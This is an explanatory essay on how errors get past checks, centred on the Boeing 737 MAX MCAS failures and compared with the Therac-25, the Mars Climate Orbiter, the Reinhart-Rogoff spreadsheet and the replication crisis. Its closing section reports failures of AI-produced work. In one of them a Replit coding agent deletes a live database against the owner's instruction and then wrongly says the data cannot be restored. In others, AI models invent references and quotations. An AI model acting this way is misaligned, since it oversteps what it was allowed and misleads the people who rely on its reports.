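In 2011 Airbus was about to sell a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The 737 sits so low that its existing engines were only 17 inches above the ground. Boeing made room for the new ones by mounting them further forward and higher.

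This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. At a high angle of attack, the MAX's engine thrust tended to push the nose up further. In a tight, high-speed turn that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, when the force should have changed smoothly.

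Boeing first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

### One false activation, step by step

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. A single bad sensor could therefore start this sequence:

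1. The sensor gives a reading that is much too high. The control column shakes to warn of a stall, and the pilots see wrong figures for speed and altitude.
2. The pilots retract the flaps, the wing panels that provide extra lift at takeoff. MCAS works only with the flaps up, so it can now activate.
3. MCAS responds to the false reading by moving the stabiliser, and the nose drops.
4. The pilots pull back on the column and use switches to move the stabiliser back.
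5. The reading is still too high, so after a pause MCAS moves the stabiliser again.
6. If the pilots undo less than MCAS adds, the stabiliser moves further in the wrong direction each time. Eventually they can't raise the nose by pulling on the column.

For example, if MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down each time it activates and the pilots then reverse only 2 degrees, the stabiliser is 2 degrees further nose-down after four activations.

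Pilots could end the sequence with two cutout switches, which cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated falsely on the same aircraft, just after a mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention the moving stabiliser or the switches, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

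Some critics blamed the airlines. Lion Air's maintenance was open to doubt, since its mechanic gave investigators photographs of a different aircraft as proof of the repair. But the captains in both crashes had each flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. Poor maintenance may help explain a bad sensor, but not why a single sensor's failure could bring down an airliner.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

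Boeing's first design for MCAS on the MAX was much weaker. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when the plane was flying at high speed and both the angle of attack and the g-force passed set limits, which rarely happens on a passenger flight. A false angle-of-attack reading alone was unlikely to trigger it.

Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the programme's senior managers approved a version of MCAS that worked at low speeds without the g-force condition. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, just over four times as far as before.

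Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, Boeing also left the change out of its certification plans and its preliminary safety assessment. Michael Teal, the MAX programme's chief engineer, was one of the managers who approved the new version. He told the House committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him.

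Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. The tanker's version used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the column. The MAX version had none of these protections. The Therac-25 had similarly reused older software without the hardware that had kept patients safe.

### The hazard rating and the four-second response

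Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by how serious its effects would be, and the rating determines how much protection the system needs. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rules did not require a second sensor at that level.

The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would treat a false activation like any other unwanted movement of the stabiliser, which they had trained for, and react within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance.

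Boeing had evidence that some pilots would respond more slowly. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic", because the aircraft gained too much speed. Boeing recorded this in at least six versions of an internal design document between 2015 and 2018, along with a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about the result.

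A test pilot in a simulator probably expects something to go wrong, while an airline crew might face the same problem just after takeoff, with several other warnings at once. Boeing could reasonably say that one slow response does not show how most pilots would react, but it had not tested that combination of warnings in a simulator. The 737 was also the only Boeing airliner without a modern alerting system that helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first. The FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive.

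A typical reaction time is also the wrong figure for judging the risk of a rare disaster. Regulators generally want catastrophic failures to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a sensor reads falsely high once in a million hours and one crew in 100 reacts too slowly (both numbers are invented). A crash would then happen once in 100 million hours, ten times too often, even though 99% of crews would react in time.

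Angle-of-attack sensors were known to be fragile. CNN later found at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

### Questions from Boeing's own engineers

Some engineers noticed the danger before the MAX carried any passengers. In December 2015 one asked whether they were "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor.

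In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept working against his attempts to adjust the stabiliser. An engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. This was false, and MCAS kept activating in both crashes.

Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot who fought MCAS might "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position. This is close to what happened in both crashes. At a meeting two days later, the participants decided that the behaviour did not break any real requirement.

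Boeing told the House committee that its experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and repeated MCAS activation, and had concluded that crews could manage with familiar procedures. Reviewers had therefore considered the problem, but they relied on the same assumption about pilots that the hazard rating was based on.

### Certification by Boeing employees

The FAA has long allowed manufacturers to do some certification work themselves. Some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to put the FAA's interests first.

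By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept control of the safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated their approval to Boeing in December 2016 and January 2017. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

This arrangement provided little of the managerial and financial independence that independent review requires. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test and did not report it to the FAA. The engineer who asked about the single sensor was also a representative. The rules did not require representatives to tell the FAA about either the test or the sensor question.

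More FAA control might not have been enough, because the agency did not understand MCAS well. The international panel found that Boeing had given information about MCAS to separate groups within the FAA, so nobody saw the whole system. FAA staff and Boeing wrote 88 issue papers on difficult features of the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. The panel thought if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have asked for an issue paper on MCAS and noticed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls.

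### Manuals that left MCAS out

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who flew the previous 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA demanded such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this customer alone.

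On 30 March 2016, a few hours after the managers approved the stronger MCAS, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only far outside normal flight. An FAA official who had not heard about the stronger version granted the request. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about that version, or whether Boeing had coordinated the managers' approval with his request.

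Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, said the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft and not burden them with system details. This is a sensible aim for a manual. Pilots could use the cutout switches without knowing about MCAS, but without a description of it they were less likely to recognise the problem quickly, and Boeing had assumed a quick response when it rated the hazard.

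The FAA approved computer-based training that took about two hours.

### Four months between the crashes

Investigators soon suspected MCAS in the Lion Air crash. On 6 and 7 November 2018, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with a false angle-of-attack reading, but neither mentioned MCAS by name. The FAA had included it in a draft and then deleted it. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it.

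In December the FAA estimated that if MCAS was left as it was, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with over 2,900 deaths. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and repeatedly said it did not have the data to justify grounding them.

The risk during a few months of repairs might have seemed small because the estimate covered decades. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, there would be one every two years, and about a 19% chance of at least one in any five months. The chance in early 2019 should have been lower, because Boeing had delivered only a small part of the planned fleet. But even a much lower chance of another crash would be hard to accept for a known fault.

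The FAA had other reasons to doubt the original safety work. In the same month, Boeing told the agency that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. FAA staff drafted a review of how Boeing had certified MCAS and found gaps in the information Boeing had provided, but no rule violations. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the risk estimate.

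In January 2019 Boeing still argued that it had been right to leave MCAS out of the manuals. It also asked the FAA to require only the lowest level of training on MCAS, in which pilots would read printed material. On 1 March the FAA warned Boeing that this might not be enough. The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed nine days later. China, the European Union and Canada, among others, grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

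### Mistake or concealment?

The House committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". Its three main examples were that Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS, did not disclose the ten-second test, and did not tell customers that a warning light was not working.

There is good evidence that the design itself was an honest error. The engineer who said MCAS would shut down with a faulty sensor was apparently just mistaken. Teal did not know how the system worked when he approved it. Boeing's experts discussed repeated activation and decided pilots could handle it. Nothing in their emails suggests they expected a crash, and Boeing had far more to lose from one than it could save on training.

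Boeing also denies hiding MCAS. It says its employees repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system and described it as new. The committee agrees that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, and says it is difficult to know whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone or showed poor judgement when it removed MCAS from the manuals and withheld the test result.

The case for concealment starts with a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. This description was technically true, and an authorised representative approved it, but the employees chose it to avoid extra scrutiny, so it was not just an honest choice of words.

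Forkner's case is harder to judge. In November 2016 he found in a simulator that MCAS worked at much lower speeds than he had believed. He messaged a colleague that he had "unknowingly" lied to the regulators. If that was true, his request in March was an honest error. But in January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document, a table of differences between the MAX and the older 737. A federal jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

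Boeing's silence about the warning light was more clearly deliberate. The light was supposed to come on when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which more than 80% of the fleet lacked. Boeing missed the mistake in a 2015 test, which looks like an honest error. But it discovered the mistake in August 2017, decided to wait until 2020 to fix it, and prepared a notice to airlines that it never sent. In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that still described the light as if it worked. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

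The FAA did not consider this light necessary for safety, and it is unclear whether the light would have prevented either crash. The episode shows that people at Boeing were willing to keep quiet about a known fault, but not that they knew MCAS was dangerous.

More openness from Boeing would probably have helped. If the FAA had seen the ten-second test and understood the redesign, it might have questioned the hazard rating and the single sensor. Telling pilots about MCAS might not have been enough, since the second crash happened four months after Boeing described the system to airlines. The most likely explanation is that Boeing's engineers made an honest but careless mistake, and that the company's efforts to avoid extra training and scrutiny made the mistake harder for others to find.

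### The criminal case

In 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a settlement and took steps to comply with anti-fraud laws. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken this agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

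In May 2025, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Under the new deal, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine and another $444.5 million for the victims' families, and to spend $455 million on its compliance, safety and quality programmes, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), a Reuters report. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing at trial.

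O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but that he had no authority to block it. Some of the families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had not properly consulted them. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), three appeal judges unanimously ruled against them in March 2026. Boeing's lawyer had told the court that more than 60 other families supported the deal. In May, the court refused to rehear the case, as Curley (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

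So no jury has decided whether Boeing committed the fraud. Its agreement to plead guilty is strong evidence that it misled the FAA, although companies sometimes plead guilty to avoid the risk of a trial. The charge was about what Boeing told regulators, so even a conviction would not have shown that the engineers who designed MCAS believed it was unsafe.

Civil cases have not settled the question either. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports compensation for the family of an engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, but the amount reflects their loss rather than Boeing's intentions.

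### Changes to the aircraft and the law

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they disagree by too much. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Boeing also repaired the warning light, and the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots.

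These changes make the aircraft much less dependent on the pilots responding quickly. If one sensor fails, MCAS should not activate, and if it activates wrongly, the pilots should still be able to control the aircraft.

Congress changed the certification rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and how it can fail. For critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave before delegating approval of safety assessments. It must also approve each of the manufacturer's employees who does certification work on the FAA's behalf.

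The Act would have required Boeing to disclose how MCAS worked and the FAA to examine the four-second assumption. But Congress kept the system of delegation, so the FAA still relies on company employees who may come under pressure. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, including interfering with safety officials' independence.

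## How the five cases compare, and how far they can be generalised

The errors range from a spreadsheet formula that skips five countries to software that pushes an airliner's nose down, so they are easier to compare by the checks that failed to stop them than by their technical details. The table gives the answers to the five questions from the Hubble example for each case.

| Case | What was the error? | What check would have shown it? | What did the existing checks assume? | What warnings came, and how did people explain them away? | How did it come to light, and after how much harm? |
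|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | The program missed quick edits, and a counter that returned to zero made it skip a safety check | A turntable sensor independent of the software | Only faulty hardware or random disturbances could make the computer go wrong | Burns and error messages; AECL said an overdose was impossible | A hospital physicist reproduced one fault after five overdoses; the other caused a sixth |
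| Mars Climate Orbiter | A file gave impulse in pound-force seconds | Comparing the file's units with its specification | The file met its specification | The data understated the thruster firings; the navigators raised it by email and nobody resolved it | Engineers found it six days after losing the spacecraft |
| Reinhart-Rogoff | A formula left out five countries, and some years were missing | Counting the countries in the average | The authors' arithmetic was right | A mean of −0.1% beside a median of 1.6%; nobody traced the gap | A student opened the spreadsheet after three years; harm from the policies is unproven |
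| Replication crisis | Flexible analysis and selective publication made chance results look like findings | Repeating the studies with new data | A significant result from an accepted method was good evidence | Ioannidis's calculation in 2005; critics disputed his assumptions | Researchers repeated many studies; they had wasted much work, but harm to the public is unproven |
| MCAS | One bad sensor could make the software push the nose down repeatedly | A simulator test with a false reading and all the warnings it sets off | Pilots would respond within about four seconds | A ten-second response in a simulator and engineers' questions; Boeing decided that crews could cope | Investigators suspected it after 189 deaths; another 157 people died before the grounding |

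### How the errors got through

Two of the errors did harm because people kept relying on earlier work after changing the conditions that had made it safe. AECL reused the Therac-20's code without many of that machine's interlocks. Boeing kept a failure analysis it had done for a much weaker version of MCAS. Leveson argues that software is never safe or unsafe by itself, because its safety depends on the system around it, and the validity of a safety analysis seems to depend on that system too.

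The replication crisis fits this pattern loosely. The 5% false-positive rate holds for one analysis chosen in advance, but researchers relied on it after trying several analyses. The orbiter's navigators also carried over expectations from an earlier spacecraft, which made the problem harder to understand but did not cause the wrong units in the file. Nothing similar happened with Reinhart and Rogoff's formula.

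In three cases, the checkers shared an assumption with the people whose work they checked. AECL's safety analysts assumed the code was sound, Boeing's reviewers expected pilots to react quickly, and psychology's peer reviewers accepted the same statistical habits as the researchers they reviewed. Shared assumptions do not explain why the orbiter and spreadsheet errors were missed. The orbiter's specification and its onboard computer both had the right units, but nobody compared them with the file. NASA's second report adds that the navigators relied entirely on tracking a single spacecraft from Earth. The plans for the lander included tracking it together with a spacecraft already in orbit around Mars, but that method was not ready when the orbiter arrived.

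These two kinds of failure need different remedies. Another reviewer with the same beliefs would probably not have saved the Therac-25's patients, but almost anyone who opened Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet and counted the countries would have found the mistake.

All five cases had warnings that people could leave unresolved. The Therac-25 is a partial exception because regulators made AECL explain the overdose in Hamilton, but the company's explanation was probably wrong. Making someone answer a warning therefore helps only if someone else can judge whether the answer is right.

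Outsiders lacked important material in every case except the orbiter, where the useful facts were available inside the project. The missing material was not always held back in bad faith. Reinhart and Rogoff and most psychologists shared about as much as their fields expected, while AECL and Boeing withheld information that hospitals, pilots or regulators needed.

Leveson and Turner describe a US Air Force rule that could have helped in both of those cases. It requires companies that build space systems for the Air Force to give users a record of every safety-related failure in testing, and of accidents with earlier systems that used similar hardware. They thought the full programme impractical for commercial products, but suggested that governments could require something similar of all manufacturers, so that no company would lose sales by being open.

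Only the Therac-25 and MCAS clearly involved approval by people who stood to gain from it. AECL judged the safety of its own machine, and Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's checking. After the Therac-25 accidents, the medical physicist J.A. Rawlinson suggested that an independent panel should analyse each new type of accelerator before hospitals used it. The orbiter's managers were under pressure to meet a schedule, but the error in the ground program went unnoticed because nobody checked its units. Reviewers in psychology usually had little to gain from passing a particular paper, and Reinhart and Rogoff's paper seems to have had no full review. Removing conflicts of interest would therefore have helped little in three of the five cases, though it might have helped most in the two that killed people.

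### Programmers who made the same mistakes separately

Case studies cannot show how often people share a mistake, but Knight and Leveson measured this in a 1986 experiment. They ran separately written programs on the same million inputs, and two or more failed on the same input about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

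Copying is an unlikely explanation too, because programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. A University of Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a University of California program failed on all 323 as well. The California program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would most likely never have failed on the same input.

Experience did not prevent shared faults either. The student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs.

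The experiment also shows that passing a test can be weak evidence that a program is correct. One programmer used the wrong variable to look up a number in a list, an ordinary slip that made the program fail 1,297 times in a million. A program with that failure rate has about a 77% chance of passing 200 random tests, and this one passed.

Most of the programs were more reliable than the students who wrote them had estimated, so the students were not overconfident. But a programmer can be modest about their own program and still not know which of their mistakes other people have also made.

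The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, but Knight and Leveson cite a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in practical use in Europe. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for ways duplicate parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it. They suggested that software might need an equivalent, and did not conclude that redundancy was useless.

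### Four theories of accidents

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as layers with holes in them. Some holes are slips by operators, and others are weaknesses that designers and managers left much earlier. An accident happens when the holes line up. The orbiter fits this well, since a programming mistake got past weak tests and an overstretched navigation team, and no course correction had been prepared. But the picture can mislead people who take it as advice to add layers, because another layer with the same hole gives almost no extra protection.

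The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that accidents were unavoidable in some systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody foresees and that leave little time to recover. Extra safety devices can make such systems more dangerous by adding new interactions. The Therac-25's editing fault fits Perrow's account, because it depended on an operator typing while the machine was setting its magnets. MCAS also fits, because Boeing added it to improve the aircraft's handling and it created a new way to crash.

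Perrow's theory does not cover the orbiter or the spreadsheet. A wrong unit in a file is a simple fault, and the navigators had five months to find it after they started using the data. The Therac-20 also counts against his doubts about safety devices, because its interlocks worked.

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttles' rockets on earlier flights, and came to treat it as acceptable as the shuttles kept returning safely. In her account, NASA's staff mostly followed their organisation's rules as they understood them. The Therac-25's operators grew used to error messages in the same way, and many psychologists regarded flexible analysis as normal. Her theory fits the engineers who designed MCAS less well, because they accepted the risk on the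 basis of an assumption about pilots, before there had been any false activations in service to get used to. It also does little to explain a formula that someone got wrong once.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A system needs limits on what it can do, and designers, managers and regulators to enforce them. An accident means that the limits or their enforcement were inadequate. On this view, a system can be dangerous even when every part works as specified. In an article on accident models, Leveson notes that the most common models assume an uncontrolled release of energy, although wrong information can now cause physical, scientific or financial losses. This broader view of accidents can include the orbiter and the two research cases.

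Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both Perrow's theory and its main rival, which holds that well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology with very few accidents. They say both theories use ambiguous concepts and confuse reliability with safety. AECL also confused the two when it took the Therac-25 software's long record as proof of safety.

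The theories lead to different advice about MCAS. Reason's theory suggests repairing several defences, including the single sensor, the hazard rating and the pilots' manual. Perrow's casts doubt on using automatic software to fix an aircraft's handling at all. Vaughan's points to how Boeing and the FAA came to see so much delegation as normal. Leveson's suggests limiting what the software can do, whatever its sensors show.

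Boeing's eventual fix included a second sensor and a limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Comparing two sensors does not help if both give the same wrong reading, but the limit should still protect the aircraft.

Leveson's theory seems the most useful of the four for designing a safer system, but it is harder to test as an explanation, because after any accident someone can say that a limit was missing. Reason's has the same weakness, since investigators can always find another hole. Perrow's is easier to test because it rules out some accidents, including two of these five.

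Leveson and Turner give a practical reason to look beyond the immediate mistake. Fixing one software fault at a time did not make the Therac-25 safe, and they expected there would always be another bug.

### The problem with studying only failures

All five cases are well known because errors escaped detection, so they cannot show how often this happens or which practices make it more likely. NASA's board found inadequate reviews in six of the eight troubled projects it examined. If inadequate reviews were equally common in successful projects, that finding would not explain why missions fail.

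Leveson's remark that a reassuring risk assessment preceded every software accident she knew of has the same problem. Many industries produce these assessments, and she gives no figures for systems that had one and never failed. AECL's numbers were still indefensible, even before any accident, because they left out programming errors.

A better method is to compare failures with successes. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000) did this by reviewing three failed missions alongside three successful ones. Six missions are too few to separate the effects of money, staffing and management, but the team could see whether the successful projects had the same faults as the failed ones.

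Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported that people who had been told how a historical event turned out rated that outcome more likely than people who had not been told did. Readers of an accident report also know the outcome. Because of the crashes, the few emails about angle-of-attack sensors stand out among all the records that the House committee collected on the MAX. Boeing's engineers must have asked about many other possible problems that never caused a crash. On days when a Therac-25 showed dozens of malfunction messages, almost all of them must have been harmless.

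The consultant in Hamilton, Boeing's test pilot and the orbiter's navigators all saw signs of danger at the time, so some of the warnings were visible without hindsight. It is fair to criticise people for not following up these warnings, but not for failing to guess which of many routine messages would matter.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Organisations rarely publish the errors they catch in time. Experiments on inspection provide some of the missing data, because researchers can plant errors and count how many of them inspectors find.

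*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) brings together many of these measurements. In four large collections of industrial data, programmers made errors in 1.9 to 3.7% of lines of code. In 14 laboratory studies, people building spreadsheets made errors in 3.9% of cells. Errors accumulate when one cell depends on others. If each cell has an independent 3.9% chance of being wrong, a result that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of including an error, and a result that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance.

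Intensive inspections of 85 working spreadsheets found errors in 94% of them. Most of the inspections were commercial audits, so the spreadsheets may not be typical, and many of the errors may have been too small to matter. Still, a faulty formula like Reinhart and Rogoff's seems to be common, and it was more unusual for a stranger to open the file and look for one.

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them:

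| Task | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Proofreading, simple spelling errors | 81% |
| Proofreading, more complex spelling errors | 66% |
| One person inspecting a spreadsheet | 60% on average |
| One person inspecting program code | 20 to 40% |

Averages also hide large differences between errors. In one experiment with 14 errors, fewer than 60% of experienced spreadsheet developers caught even the simplest ones, and for three of the errors the figure was below 10%. Panko warns that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors of omission. He says people find these figures hard to believe because they remember the errors they fixed and have no way to count the ones they missed.

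Extra reviewers help, but less than they would if they missed different errors. In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and the groups found 83%. If each student's misses had been independent, pooling three students' lists would have found about 95%. The gap suggests that the same errors were hard for most of the students.

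Working together, the groups only combined the errors their members had already found, and one group lost an error that a member had caught. *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* also supports working separately. It tested seven methods with 59 experienced professionals, and the most effective ones used pairs who tested the program independently and then pooled their results.

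Code review in companies is usually lighter than these inspections. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind, and mainly spread knowledge and make code easier to maintain. The paper argues for replacing human reviewers with AI agents, so its evidence against human review may be selective. But *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites a separate finding that 75% of the defects reviewers caught affected how easy the code would be to maintain, not whether it worked.

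Rahman and colleagues also examined 330,343 sets of code changes from 182 projects. Each extra file in a set lowered the odds that reviewers would comment on any given file by about 8.7%. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. The comments may still have been useful, because reviewers may comment most on the riskiest code, and a later bug fix is only a rough sign that a review missed something.

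Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment that gives clearer evidence of how reviewers' attention fades. Its 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file they saw than in the last.

All these figures suggest that reviewers often miss errors, but they do not show how often a missed error causes serious harm. Most of the faulty spreadsheets in Panko's survey presumably caused none. The Therac-20 offers a better clue. It had the same editing fault as the Therac-25 but hurt nobody, probably because its interlocks could stop the beam even when the software was wrong.

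## Failures in use traced to AI-produced work

Errors in AI-produced work have exposed private data, deleted a live database and put invented references into a government report. Accounts of these events mention no deaths, and the documented harm is far smaller than in the Therac-25 or MCAS cases. Much larger outages hit Microsoft, US air traffic control and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026. Many people blamed AI, but there is no public evidence that AI wrote any of the faulty work.

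### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. In February 2026 the security firm Wiz reported that one wrong setting let anyone on the internet read the site's database. The database held 1.5 million authentication tokens (secret codes that give access to an account), 35,000 email addresses and every private message on the site.

Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that an AI wrote all of the site's code. *AI-Generated Code Is Creating a New Kind of Safety Risk* (Ries, 2026) adds that nobody ever read the code and that any competent developer would have caught the mistake. The first claim is hard to confirm, because Ries is retelling the incident in an opinion article. The second seems right, since a developer could have found the mistake by trying to read the database without logging in. Ordinary use of the site would not have revealed it, because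 everything worked for the people who were supposed to have access.

AI clearly wrote the faulty software, but it may not have made the mistake more likely, because human programmers have been leaving databases open for years.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin described the episode online as it happened, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it and apologised.

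No safeguard kept the agent from changing the live data. Masad promised to separate each customer's development database from the live one, so that a mistake made during development could not affect real records. Like an interlock, this separation does not depend on the agent behaving correctly.

AI's role is certain here, but the deletion may not have been an honest error, because Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his permission and it may have knowingly ignored him. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can give a plausible explanation of its behaviour that has little to do with the real cause.

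The agent's second mistake is a better example. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and it worked. If he had trusted the agent's answer, he might have lost the records for good.

### Invented references

The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the report came out in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also included an invented quotation from a judge. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model for part of the work, and repaid the last instalment of its fee.

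Deloitte did not say that the model had invented the references, but language models are well known for doing this, and a human consultant is unlikely to. Looking up the references would have exposed the error. The government said the report's recommendations still stood, so the direct harm was mostly to Deloitte's reputation and readers' trust.

In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors, including made-up quotations. Wingate's ruling had temporarily blocked a state law. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual review.

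### What failed in November 2026

The outages of November 2026 did much more damage. On 12 November, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world, and Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, was down for nearly 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failures to a hidden Windows defect on the gateway servers that carry Exchange Online's traffic. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explains in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) that the defect came from a fix the company had started to install in July.

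The failure developed in four steps:

1. About 14% of the gateway servers' capacity was already out of service.
2. An automated system moved Teams traffic onto the gateways that Exchange Online was using.
3. North American traffic reached its daily peak, and under this load the defect made servers stop responding.
4. Their traffic moved to the remaining servers, which overloaded in turn.

At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) notes that a mechanism that should have contained the failure also did not work.

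The defect made tasks queue for a shared resource, and the queuing was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests had missed it because they used different traffic and mostly weaker machines. The fix was therefore close to unverified, despite the tests and more than three months of normal service.

The day after Microsoft's failure, the FAA stopped flights across the United States for about four hours after radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. In a preliminary explanation to Congress, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said that a technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. The technician tried again on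 13 November, not knowing that the fibre-optic line had a fault, and "ultimately forced it through". The router then flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line.

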